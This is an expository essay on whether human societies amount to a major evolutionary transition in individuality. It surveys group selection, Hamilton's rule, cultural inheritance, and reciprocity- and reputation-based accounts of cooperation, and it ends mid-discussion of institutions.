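# The case against seeing human societies as a major evolutionary transition

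## What biologists mean by a major transition

A major evolutionary transition is an event in which living things that could reproduce on their own come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Single cells became bodies this way, and solitary insects became colonies. Over the past few decades, several biologists and social scientists have proposed that humans are going through such a transition, with societies as the larger whole. Critics reject the proposal for different reasons, and part of the disagreement arises because biologists use the term "major transition" in two senses.

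The modern discussion starts from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They wanted to explain why some lineages became so much more complex over three and a half billion years, when nothing in the theory of natural selection implies that lineages must. They argued that much of the increase came in a small number of steps. In *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke (2014) credits them with noticing that, across these otherwise very different events, things that once replicated independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" afterwards.

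Three examples come up often. The eukaryotic cell, the kind found in animals, plants and fungi, arose when one single-celled organism came to live inside another. The inner organism's descendants are mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and can no longer replicate outside it. Bodies arose when cells stayed together after dividing. Clarke gives an estimate of at least 25 independent origins, while the philosopher Samir Okasha gives at least 16 in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper that shares the book's title. The third example is insect colonies. Among the higher termites, queens can no longer feed their young and workers can no longer have any, so neither can reproduce without the other. Biologists call species with such a division between breeders and helpers eusocial, and often call the most integrated colonies superorganisms. These transitions were not inevitable, since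 many cells and insects still live alone.

### The broad sense and the narrow sense

The pattern that Clarke quotes is one of two characterizations in the 1995 book. The other, which is broader, describes a major transition as a change in how living things store and transmit information. The book's list of eight transitions therefore includes the switch from RNA to DNA, the origin of sex and, last, the step from primate societies to human societies with language.

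There is a serious case for counting language as a major transition. New systems of inheritance tend to begin by allowing only a few variants. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls this limited heredity and contrasts it with systems in which the possible variants vastly outnumber the individuals who could ever carry them. Genes and language are both systems of the second kind. But language changes what one generation can pass to the next, and this need not create a new higher-level individual. Learning to speak does not take away a child's ability to reproduce outside her society.

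The narrow sense covers only events that create a new individual, which biologists call evolutionary transitions in individuality. Clarke explains what "a new individual" means using cells as an example. Before the transition, single cells differ from one another, the differences affect how many descendants each cell leaves, and offspring inherit their parents' advantage or disadvantage. Natural selection therefore acts on cells. After the transition, all of this is true of clumps of cells and, in the ideal case, no longer true of the cells within a clump. Clarke grants that real organisms almost never reach this ideal.

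Szathmáry has defended keeping the two senses together, as "a feature rather than a bug". Okasha takes him to mean that new individuals often need a new form of inheritance before they can be complete. A body with different tissues, for instance, requires cells that pass on their type when they divide. Okasha would still drop the broad sense. He finds "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" murky, and he thinks that only the narrow sense picks out events similar enough that a single theory might explain them. According to Clarke, most authors now prefer a definition close to the narrow one. The narrow sense also matters more for human societies, because the striking claim is that they are becoming individuals, while hardly anyone disputes that language changed how people pass on what they know.

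Some writers therefore accept human societies as a major transition in one sense and reject them in the other. Szathmáry keeps societies with language at the end of his revised list. But he says they are not a transition in individuality by the standard of a body, a termite mound or a beehive, and are one only "in another sense" that depends on language and culture. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) criticizes the whole comparison but takes a fairly similar position, that the broad framework may still be useful for understanding social change but the theory of new individuals does not carry over.

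### Two conditions and two steps

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a major transition in the narrow sense. The first is mutual dependence, which means that units that could replicate independently before the transition can now replicate only as part of the larger unit. The second is negligible conflict within the group, which means conflict low enough that a biologist can treat the group as a single organism built to maximize its own reproductive success.

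Mutual dependence makes sense only relative to a stated group, because every organism depends on others somehow. A male lion needs a lioness to mate with and zebras to eat, but his body is an individual because its cells cannot reproduce apart from one another. Negligible conflict still allows for some conflict, since animals count as individuals even though mutant cells can multiply at the expense of the body they live in. Whether a group counts as an individual can also differ from trait to trait. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony behaves as one unit when it forages or clears away refuse, but the queen and workers are in open conflict over how much to invest in sons and daughters.

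A species can meet one condition but not the other. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but their queens can breed without the soldiers that defend them, so there is no mutual dependence. *Melipona* bees are mutually dependent, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. Slime moulds meet neither condition, and West and colleagues say the same of humans.

The test does not include self-sacrifice, such as a worker bee dying for its hive. Some bacteria burst, killing themselves, to release substances that reduce competition, and West and colleagues do not count even this extreme altruism as a major transition.

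A lineage reaches these conditions in two steps. Individuals first form a cooperative group. The group then becomes more integrated, as members take on different tasks, become so specialized that they cannot do without one another, and communicate in ways that coordinate the whole. The biologist Andrew Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, adds a stage between group formation and group transformation, in which something has to keep the young group from falling apart. Slime moulds of the genus *Dictyostelium* have formed groups without transforming them. Their cells can live singly for many generations and gather into a multicellular fruiting body only when their environment turns harsh. Human societies cooperate, and they also have specialists and a powerful means of communication, which is much of why people are tempted to compare them with bodies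 and colonies.

### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

Cooperation has a standing problem. A member that takes the benefits of the group and skips the costs should leave more offspring than its companions do, and its kind should spread until the cooperation is gone. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how help could survive this when it goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes for helping. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a costly act of help when

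*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0 for strangers.

Suppose an animal gives up two offspring so that her full sister can raise five more. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, more than the 2 she gives up, so helping spreads. If the recipient is a half-sister, *rb* is only 1.25 and helping does not spread. If the recipient is a stranger, no benefit to her is large enough, and helping can spread only if some of the benefit returns to the helper or her kin. For example, unrelated ants sometimes start a nest together because each has a better chance that way than alone.

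An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effect on others' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related to it. The helper in the example loses 2 and gains 2.5, so the act raises her inclusive fitness by 0.5. Evolutionary theory predicts that organisms will behave as though they were maximizing this quantity, even when this harms their group. The hard part of a transition is creating conditions in which members who maximize their own inclusive fitness also maximize the group's success.

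The rule shows what such circumstances can look like. A young insect that could become a worker has to "choose" between raising siblings and raising offspring of her own. Bourke writes the rule for her case with two relatednesses, one on each side: helping spreads when *b* times her relatedness to siblings exceeds *c* times her relatedness to offspring. If her mother mates with one male for life, both figures are 0.5 and cancel out, which leaves *b* > *c*. The worker then does best by whatever produces the most young, and so does the colony. In a clone both figures are 1 and the same thing happens. But if her mother's other young are half-siblings, the worker gains only when she can raise more than two of them for every offspring she forgoes, and there is a range of cases in which her interest and the colony's part ways. (Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual system of sex determination that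 complicates these figures.)

So negligible conflict is a much stricter requirement than Hamilton's rule. A big enough benefit can make it worthwhile to help a half-sibling without making the two siblings' interests the same. Consistent with this, West and colleagues report that obligate multicellularity evolved only in groups of clones, and obligate eusociality only where offspring stayed to help a parent that was asexual or monogamous for life. Bourke accepts that equal relatedness is important but thinks it may not be a complete explanation, since members of a family, unlike members of a clone, can still conflict over matters such as which female will replace the founding queen.

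### Transitions among relatives and among strangers

Relatedness cannot explain every transition, because the partners in the first eukaryotic cell belonged to different species. The biologist David Queller therefore divided transitions into "fraternal" ones, among relatives, and "egalitarian" ones, among unrelated partners.

Bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions, in which similar units join or stay together, gain at first from sheer numbers, and divide up the work only later. Because the units share genes, some can give up reproduction entirely and still have their genes passed on. The eukaryotic cell arose through an egalitarian transition, in which the partners had different abilities from the start. Neither partner could give up reproduction, because the other's offspring could not replace its own. Szathmáry gives the example of lichens, which are partnerships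 of fungi and algae: a fungal cell cannot produce an algal one. He argues that fairness in reproduction is the main control on conflict in these partnerships. A microbe that passes only from a host to the host's own offspring can multiply its lineage only by helping the host reproduce.

Human societies fit neither type well. Their members belong to one species, as in a fraternal transition, but most are not close kin, and Szathmáry describes the human case as a mixture of the two types. Low relatedness among fellow citizens does not by itself rule out a transition, but anyone who proposes one has to identify some other arrangement that ties each member's reproduction to the success of the group.

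### Selection between groups

Many who write about transitions prefer to compare groups directly. Group selection is the part of natural selection due to differences in success between groups. A trait that puts its bearers at a disadvantage inside every group can still spread if the groups with more bearers do sufficiently better than the rest. In *Social Revolution*, a review of an earlier book by Bourke, the philosopher Jonathan Birch notes that this method and Hamilton's make the same predictions when biologists measure the relevant quantities accurately.

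In cultural group selection, norms and institutions spread because the groups that have them outlast or absorb other groups, or because other groups copy them. People learn these norms, so the groups need not differ genetically. Nejad Kourki regards cultural group selection as the conceptual foundation for attempts to find transitions in individuality in human history, since a society could become a new individual only if selection among societies shaped it.

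### What a critic may deny

Someone who says that human societies are not a major transition, in the narrow sense, may be denying any of three things.

- **That a transition has happened.** West and colleagues deny this when they class humans among the species that have not made one. Their verdict concerns people as they are now, and it is silent on where societies are heading.
- **That a transition is under way.** Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, examines 12,000 years of growth in the size of societies, in specialization and in people's dependence on one another, as possible signs that individuals are becoming parts of a larger unit. To answer an argument of this sort, a critic needs evidence about trends. The biologist Daniel McShea goes further still: as Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, report,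 he holds that no such transition has happened, is going on or is likely soon.
- **That the concept applies at all.** Nejad Kourki argues that societies typically do not reproduce as organisms do, and so lack what a new individual would need. If that is right, to ask how far along they are is a mistake.

In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns tentatively suggested that humans had begun a major transition but stalled before completing it. This idea is compatible with much of this criticism, because it does not require that humans completed the transition or are still moving towards it. To reject it, a critic has to show either that no such transition ever began or that societies are not the kind of thing in which one could begin.

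## The case that human societies are part way through a transition

Stearns asked in the title of his 2007 article whether humans are "stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition from individual to group". He sees the tension between individual and group interests as a key part of the human condition, and an unfinished transition would help to explain that tension.

In *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, an outline for a planned book, Stearns describes a transition from the individual through the family to the larger group, and he suspects that farming interrupted it. Before farming, people lived in small groups of close relatives. Some 300 to 500 generations ago, they began to live in large groups whose members were only distantly related. Under Hamilton's rule, that change would make it harder for helping to spread. If the typical recipient of help is a first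 cousin (*r* = 0.125), helping spreads when the recipient gains more than eight times what the helper loses. If relatedness is 0.01, the recipient has to gain more than a hundred times what the helper loses.

According to Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Stearns also saw migration and trade as obstacles to a transition because they weaken genetic selection between groups. Migrants carry their genes with them, so neighbouring groups become more alike and selection has fewer differences to act on. Trade makes groups depend on one another. Carmel draws another obstacle from Stearns's article, which is that cultural evolution once favoured cooperation but does so less as groups grow and people become loyal to many groups at once.

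### Suppressing competition within the group

The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks that humans got much further than this, and long before farming. In *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions*, Wilson, Van Vugt and O'Gorman start from the consensus biologists reached in the 1960s that traits that serve the group can evolve only through selection between groups, and that such selection is almost always weaker than selection between individuals within a group. They accept the first claim but reject the second. They argue that selection between groups sometimes becomes the stronger force, and that a major transition occurs when it does.

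An example shows how the two forces can oppose each other. Suppose one group has eight helpers and two non-helpers, and another has two helpers and eight non-helpers. In the first group, where help is plentiful, each non-helper leaves ten offspring and each helper nine. In the second, each non-helper leaves five and each helper four. Helpers leave fewer offspring than non-helpers in both groups, so their share of each group falls. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to 57 per cent, because the first group produces 92 offspring and the second only 48.

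Now suppose that members can punish anyone who does not help, and that punishment leaves the offender with one fewer offspring but does not reduce the punisher's own number. The proportion of helpers then no longer falls within either group, and it rises to 62 per cent overall.

Wilson thinks something like this happened to our ancestors. In most primate species, some individuals dominate the others. In small human societies, according to Wilson and colleagues, nobody can, because the other members can easily notice, discuss and punish selfish behaviour. The result is a guarded egalitarianism, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a group that achieves it a "moral community". He based the idea on the hunter-gatherer societies anthropologists have studied, most of which are egalitarian.

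Wilson restated the argument in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), where he also proposed that cooperation came before human intelligence. Many researchers had assumed that intelligence came first and made wide cooperation possible. In his account, early humans first found a way to keep bullies in check, perhaps by throwing stones at them, which humans do far better than other primates. Selection between groups then favoured mental forms of cooperation, such as pointing, teaching and the use of symbols, which would have been of little use among rivals.

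Part of the case is that human societies resemble other major transitions, which are rare and have large consequences. A society like ours evolved only once among primates, and humans spread over the globe and eliminated other hominid species. Wilson and colleagues add some evidence about how groups think, from an experiment based on the game of twenty questions. Groups did better than individuals, and their advantage grew as the words became harder to guess. A group's score did not depend on how well its members played alone. These results support the idea that groups can have abilities of their own, but they don't show how those abilities evolved.

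### Culture as the main form of inheritance

Wilson holds that early humans became cooperative partly through changes in their genes, so Stearns's point about migration is a problem for him. Waring and Wood think the point matters much less than it seems to. They argue that culture is replacing genes as the main way humans inherit what they need to survive, and that the individual is giving way to the cultural group as a result. Their argument has four steps.

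The first is that culture adapts faster. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, make the comparison with a version of the breeder's equation, a standard formula for how quickly selection changes a trait:

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

Δ*Z* is the rate of change. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. *S* measures how strongly selection favours some versions of the trait over others, and *G* is the time between generations. For genes, *G* is two or three decades. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be a few seconds. Other things being equal, a practice that people pass on a year after learning it would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait with a 25-year generation. Waring and Wood argue that *h*² and *S* can also be higher for culture,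 since teachers correct their pupils' mistakes and learners can choose to copy the most successful people.

Second, culture divides people into groups more sharply than genes do. People conform to those around them and mark their membership in visible ways, so two groups can remain different even while people move between them. Groups with effective institutions can then spread, even if their members are somewhat worse off. Early farmers had worse health and nutrition than the people before them, yet organized and well-armed farming states came to cover most of the world. Larger groups may also adapt faster. In Oceania, for example, islands with more people tended to have more complex technology.

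When genes and culture evolve together, they sometimes reinforce each other, as when dairy farming spread along with the genes that let adults digest milk. At one time, genes seem to have held culture back. Stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, which Waring and Wood consider perhaps the best evidence of a genetic limit. Since then, they argue, culture has mostly led, and it increasingly solves problems before genes can respond, which they call cultural pre-emption. For example, Caesarean sections save women who might once have died in childbirth, which weakens selection against the traits that make birth dangerous. A daughter born this way is slightly more likely to need the operation herself.

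The last step is from inheritance to individuality, and much of the argument rests on it, because a new form of inheritance need not create a new individual. Waring and Wood argue that the most important cultural adaptations, such as hospitals, irrigation systems and armies, belong to groups rather than individuals. If people rely more and more on these adaptations to survive, their fate depends increasingly on which group they belong to, and selection acts increasingly on groups. A losing group need not die out, since its members can join or copy a more successful one. Waring and Wood therefore reject the idea that the transition has stalled. In their view, genetic mixing has no bearing on a transition that happens through culture, and they describe this one as "ongoing and accelerating".

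They later proposed two measures of how far the transition has gone. The first is culture's share of what culture and genes together explain about people's traits. The second is the share of the variation in individual fitness that lies between groups. If differences between countries accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in how many surviving children people have, the second measure would be 0.3 for countries. Both measures start near 0 and would approach 1 at the end of the transition.

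Waring and Wood judge that humans have recently entered the last of three stages, but they base this on a review of examples such as medicine and education and give no calculated value for either index. They also acknowledge that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. According to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the team is developing mathematical and computer models of the process and plans to start collecting long-term data.

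If the transition were completed, groups would control their members' reproduction through medical technology, regulation and norms about family size, much as a body confines reproduction to certain cells. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, call the result a population of "cultural superorganisms" and treat it as hypothetical.

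### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel tried to settle the question by measurement. He and the philosopher Ayelet Shavit had earlier compared several transitions to multicellular bodies and insect colonies and found a common pattern. As the new units grew by many orders of magnitude, their members became more specialized. Early on, the members also lost the ability to live and reproduce apart from the whole, a condition Carmel calls inseparability. He then looked for the same pattern in human history.

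For size, Carmel took the largest polity in existence at each time, meaning a tribe, city-state, nation or empire, and estimated its population to the nearest power of ten. For specialization he counted distinct occupations. His main estimates are these:

| Time | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | Hunter-gatherer bands, grouped into tribes | 25–40 in a band | 2–4 |
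| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Natufian settlements in the Levant | A few thousand | No sign of an increase |
| 5,800–5,100 years ago | Uruk, in Mesopotamia | About 90,000, with its hinterland | More than 10 |
| 5,100 years ago | Unified Egypt | 0.9 million | More than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
| 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million | – |
| 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | 10–100 million | Several hundred |
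| Recent decades | China (size), United States (occupations) | Over 1 billion | 5,412 |

The largest polity grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion, an increase of seven orders of magnitude. Growth was very uneven. The largest polity took about 1,300 years to go from thousands to millions, and then another 4,400 to reach a billion. Carmel recorded only new highs, so his figures show how large societies have become but give little information about how long any of them lasted. He does note that polities often collapse quickly, and takes this as a sign that the transition is at an early stage.

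Inseparability is the most important of Carmel's criteria and has the weakest evidence. There are no data on how often people in the distant past left a society and founded an independent one, so Carmel inferred inseparability from specialization. A few hunter-gatherers know most of what their band knows and could, with luck, start again elsewhere, whereas a few residents of Uruk could not have rebuilt a city that relied on potters, metalworkers, weavers and clerks. He therefore treats inseparability as nearly complete from the first city-states onwards.

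Human societies lack one part of the pattern, a division between members that reproduce and members that do not. In the biological cases, this is the first specialization to appear, and it appears in units with only hundreds of members. Human societies have thousands of occupations but not this division, even among a billion people. Carmel's explanation, taken from the biologist Eva Jablonka, is that a biological transition works by changing genes and so needs some units to out-reproduce others, whereas a society can change through its members' behavior alone.

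Carmel concludes by hypothesizing that human society is undergoing a "socio-cultural transition in individuality". He grants that each of his trends could have arisen without a transition, and he offers further predictions to test the hypothesis, including that societies will exert more control over their members.

### Where the versions disagree

The deepest disagreement is over what is inherited. Waring and Wood read Stearns as asking about genetic selection between groups, and many supporters of cultural group selection agree with him on that question. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) explains that selfish migrants can enter an altruistic group and multiply there until the genetic differences between groups disappear. Cultural differences can survive migration if newcomers adopt local customs or face punishment for breaking them. Wilson's account includes both kinds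 of inheritance, with genetic evolution shaping small groups first and cultural selection enlarging them after farming began.

This is why farming plays such different roles in these accounts. For Stearns, it blocked the transition by bringing distant relatives together. For Wilson, it increased the scale of a transition that had already taken place. The economist Lisi Krall treats it as a turning point in its own right. In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* (2023), Krall compares grain farming in humans with fungus farming in ants and termites, and argues that in each case a new whole emerged.

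Dates vary even more widely. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, like Wilson, trace the process to early hominins, whose cooperation eventually led to egalitarian societies with little internal competition. Supporters of the "social protocell" hypothesis, who regard an early human group and its traditions as a primitive individual, think such individuals emerged as much as two million years ago. Carmel's evidence comes from the last 12,000 years, and the sharpest changes he finds come with cities. Wilson compares small egalitarian bands to beehives, but Carmel sees them as what societies were like before the change. Carmel also thinks that the first city-states probably replaced equality with coercion. If powerful people in those cities left more children than others did, then by Wilson's standard the cities were a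 step backwards.

Nearly everyone calls the transition incomplete, but they mean different things by it. Wilson thinks that no transition is ever complete, since even inside a body some genes spread at the expense of others, and he calls human groups "crude superorganisms", a phrase he takes from the ecologist Peter Richerson. Stearns means that the process may have stopped. Waring and Wood mean that it has far to go and is speeding up. A few writers regard it as finished. According to Waring and Wood, these include Powers and colleagues, who locate the transition in the creation of institutions.

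There is also little agreement on which group is the new individual. Carmel mainly studies polities, but he suggests that one could also treat the whole global network of almost eight billion people as a single unit. That would be hard to reconcile with Waring and colleagues' argument that complex adaptations evolve in a population of competing units, because a single world society would have no competitors.

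### Which critiques apply to which version

Explanations of cooperation by reciprocity, reputation and kinship do the most damage to Wilson's argument. He attributes moral rules and the punishment of selfishness to selection between groups, while these explanations attribute the same behaviour to benefits for individuals and their relatives. Carmel's figures do not depend on why people cooperate.

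The objection that group selection is only a metaphor applies mainly to its cultural versions. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in Edge's *The False Allure of Group Selection* that people use the term for many distinct things, including any competition among groups, such as war. This objection applies to Waring and Wood because their groups can succeed by absorbing people or by being copied. Wilson's model is more definite because it counts the offspring each group adds to the next generation. The dispute over his model is about whether selection between human groups was ever strong enough, which is an empirical question.

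West and colleagues' conditions for a major transition are mutual dependence and negligible conflict. Humans have not completed a transition by this standard, which counts against Wilson's claim that our ancestors' groups became the primate equivalent of bodies or beehives. Stearns, Carmel, and Waring and Wood can all accept that humans don't meet the conditions today.

Nejad Kourki's objection that societies do not reproduce is more serious for Carmel and for Waring and Wood, because they expect the society itself to become what selection acts on. The objection is less serious for Wilson, whose account only requires groups to differ in how many offspring their members leave. Doubts about whether a transition can stop half-way and stay there are mainly a problem for Stearns.

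## Explaining human cooperation by reciprocity, reputation and kinship

Many critics of Wilson think that the behaviour he explains by selection between groups, such as standing up to a bully, usually benefits the individual who does it or their relatives. Pinker argues this in his essay for Edge. He thinks two older explanations, nepotism and reciprocity, account for a vast amount of human cooperation, given that people talk, remember and care about their reputations.

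### Meeting again

Suppose that a helper loses *c* and the recipient gains a larger amount *b*. If two people meet only once, each does best by refusing to help, whatever the other does. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that repeated meetings can change this.

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derives the condition by comparing two strategies. A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last time. A defector never helps. After each meeting there is a chance *w* that the same two people will meet again, so on average they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times. Two reciprocators help each other every time, and each earns *b* − *c* per meeting. A defector who meets a reciprocator gets *b* once and nothing after that. Where reciprocators are common, a reciprocator therefore outdoes a defector when

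(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) > *b*

which simplifies to

*w* > *c*/*b*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of meeting again has to be above one third for a reciprocator to earn more than a defector. If the chance is one half, a pair meets twice on average, so a reciprocator earns 4 and a defector 3. If it is one fifth, the reciprocator earns 2.5 and the defector still earns 3.

This condition specifies when reciprocity can survive, but not how it starts. In a population of defectors, a lone reciprocator loses *c* at every first meeting and gets nothing back, so defection is stable too. Kinship could solve this problem. If *w* is 0.9, two reciprocators each gain 20 from their repeated interactions, while a reciprocator loses only 1 to a defector. Reciprocity can then spread even if one in twenty of a reciprocator's partners is another reciprocator, and people who deal with relatives slightly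 more often than chance might easily reach that figure.

Pinker thinks that human emotions fit this theory well. People feel grateful to those who help them and angry at those who exploit them, and they feel contrite when they have exploited someone they may need later. They also do small favours for strangers, since a favour sometimes begins a long and useful relationship. They can't know in advance which strangers they will see again, so some of their kindness goes to people they never do. (Pinker explains generosity in one-shot laboratory games in much the same way.)

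### Being known

In a large society, many dealings are between people who will not meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that helping can still pay if people direct their help towards those who have helped others. Nowak's condition for this has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity. Let *q* be the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and suppose that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. When two cooperators meet, each earns *b* − *c*. A defector gets *b* from a cooperator only when the cooperator doesn't know who she is dealing with, so the defector earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperators do better when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), or

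*q* > *c*/*b*

With the same numbers as before, a trader who met each customer only once would still have reason to deal honestly if more than a third of them had heard how she treated the others.

Reputation is hard to use when people keep a simple tally of who has helped and who has refused. Someone who refuses to help a known cheat damages her own score, but helping the cheat keeps cheating profitable. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found that this dilemma produces cycles of cooperation and defection when people meet at random.

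One remedy is a better rule for judging others, such as one that lets people refuse to help a cheat without damaging their own reputation. Theorists have identified eight such norms, the "leading eight", and according to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, cooperation becomes almost universal when everyone adopts one of them. People also have to agree on who deserves a good reputation. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models individuals who choose between their own judgement of others and a public institution's scores. In the model, trust in the institution can spread from person to person, depending on the institution's size and how much bad behaviour it tolerates.

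Some field evidence also suggests that reputation matters to people outside industrial societies. Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016), in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, ran cooperation games in a foraging society. Depending on the version of the game, participants could punish those who did not cooperate, build a good public image, or do both. All three versions raised cooperation, but only the one with image-building alone left people significantly richer on average than the game with neither option.

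### Choosing partners

Roberts's other remedy is to let people choose their partners instead of having to deal with whomever they meet. In his model, this brought cooperation close to its maximum, and defectors lost out because nobody picked them.

Partner choice may also explain why people care about fairness. If two equally good hunters together bring home ten kilos of meat and one insists on keeping seven, the other can leave and find someone who will split it evenly. A hunter who settles for three will always find partners, but she will get less meat with each of them than she could. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue that human morality evolved under this sort of competition for partners, in which the best strategy was to share costs and benefits impartially. Impartial shares need not be equal. Baumard and colleagues report that in economic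 games, the players' effort and talent affect how people divide the money.

The psychologist Felix Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, accepts much of this but points out that people often set merit aside to help someone in need. A sick hunter, for example, has little to offer a partner. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, suggests that people may compete to look like desirable partners and so give more than a fair share. This could explain some help to the needy, at least when others are likely to hear about it.

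### Relatives and honorary relatives

Hamilton's rule already explains why people favour their relatives. Among many examples, Pinker notes that people are far more likely to feed relatives, live near them, donate organs to them and leave them money. He adds that people cannot see shared genes, so they recognize kin by cues, which others can imitate. As a result, people extend some of the loyalty they feel towards relatives to adopted children, fellow soldiers, members of a fraternity or a church, and even a "fatherland". Anthropologists call such people fictive kin.

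Pinker argues against group selection that if evolution had given people an instinct to serve their group, they would not need to present it as a family, with myths of common descent and matching rituals. This is a good argument against an inborn loyalty to groups as such, but it is weaker against cultural group selection, because people learn myths and rituals from their group, and a group with effective ones might well outlast its rivals. Fictive kinship also shows how little real kinship can explain in large societies, since citizens who call each other brothers are almost unrelated.

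### Why large groups are a problem

The main objection to these explanations is that reciprocity works best in pairs. In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled reciprocity in groups and found that it weakens quickly as groups grow.

In a pair, a reciprocator can stop helping a defector without hurting anyone else. But suppose ten villagers maintain a well and one shirks. If another stops work in protest, she punishes the shirker but also the eight who did their share, and they may stop too. If the villagers instead agree to tolerate one or two shirkers, each villager has a reason to be one of them.

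Reciprocity is also harder to get started in large groups. If one person in ten is a reciprocator and people join groups at random, a reciprocator in a pair has a one in ten chance of finding another, but in a group of ten the chance that all nine others are reciprocators is one in a billion. Kinship improves these odds. According to *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016), modest relatedness is enough if reciprocators keep cooperating as long as a small fraction of the group does, but relatedness must be high if they require nearly everyone to cooperate.

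Theorists disagree about how general the 1988 result is. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, calls the argument premature because its reciprocators cooperate fully or not at all. He let them adjust their contributions gradually to the group's average, and this significantly changed the results in favour of reciprocity. But *Super-Additive Cooperation*, which also lets people vary how much they help, finds that repeated interaction does not reliably support cooperation. The difference may come from which strategies each model allows. In the second model, repeated interaction fails because of "ambiguous reciprocity", a way of responding to partners that modellers had generally ruled out. Competition between groups did not reliably support cooperation on its own either, but combining it with repeated interaction worked much better than their separate effects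 would suggest. This makes it harder to explain cooperation by individual or group mechanisms alone.

Laboratory evidence is somewhat more encouraging for the individual side. In the experiment reported in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, letting people choose partners by reputation greatly increased cooperation in both smaller and larger groups. But even the larger groups were far smaller than a city, and in computer simulations that run for many generations, reputation has worked less well as groups grow.

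Most defenders of individual incentives don't claim that plain reciprocity holds a city together. They reply first that people can punish only the offender. If the villagers fine or shun the one who shirks, the other eight lose nothing and have no reason to stop work. But someone has to confront the shirker, and everyone would rather leave this to a neighbour, which economists call a second-order free-rider problem. Pinker answers that punishing need not be a great burden, since a few people can easily damage a shirker's belongings and earn their neighbours' gratitude. In larger societies, he adds, people are paid to enforce the rules, since "police, judges, and jailers don't work for nothing."

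### Making cooperation pay

Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, build a general theory on this reply. By an institution they mean a process in which people negotiate rules and then follow them when they interact. They rely on the folk theorem from game theory, which holds roughly that cooperation can sustain itself when people keep interacting indefinitely, care enough about the future, and cannot completely hide what they do. In principle, this is possible in groups of any size, as long as enough information about people's past conduct circulates.

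People can use institutions to create these conditions where they are missing. Between 1200 and 1800, most villages that shared farmland in the Italian Alps came to require a majority vote before anyone could buy or sell the right to use it. This made it hard for families to cheat and then leave, so they had to think about their future in the village. Other communities that share pastures or irrigation canals appoint monitors and hold regular assemblies where members exchange information.

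Some communities also let a person who catches a cheat keep part of the fine. Suppose an inspection costs the monitor 1, the fine is 10 and the monitor keeps a fifth of it. Inspecting then pays if more than half of inspections find a cheat. But a monitor paid only in this way earns less as people become more honest. Communities can avoid this problem by rewarding monitors with a salary or a good reputation in the village.

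In the Law Merchant system of medieval Europe, traders could pay a judge to record a complaint against a partner who had cheated them. They could also pay to find out whether a new partner had outstanding complaints. The judge could impose a fine but could not collect it. Traders paid their fines anyway, because they would lose future business if they didn't. So a court with no power to coerce could support honest trade among people who might deal with each other only once.

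But judges can take bribes, and monitors can ignore offences. In *The social leverage effect*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) ask why an institution should be any more stable than the cooperation it supports. Their example is the communal forests of rural Japan, where every villager was tempted to take too much wood and offenders were hard to catch. The villages hired "detectives" to find and fine them. A detective could abuse the job, but villagers would probably notice, and he would lose a reputation he had worked hard to earn. Concern for reputation could therefore keep the detectives honest, even though it was not enough to stop villagers from taking too much wood.

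In their model, people sometimes deal with strangers who have to decide whether to trust them, and sometimes can contribute to an institution. The only reward for honesty or for contributing is a better reputation. In the main numerical example, others see an honest act a quarter of the time, the next round brings a stranger half the time, and a stranger's trust is worth 2. The expected reward for honesty is therefore at most ¼ × ½ × 2 = 0.25, even for someone who values the future as much as the present. Without an institution, nobody will be honest when being honest means giving up more than 0.25.

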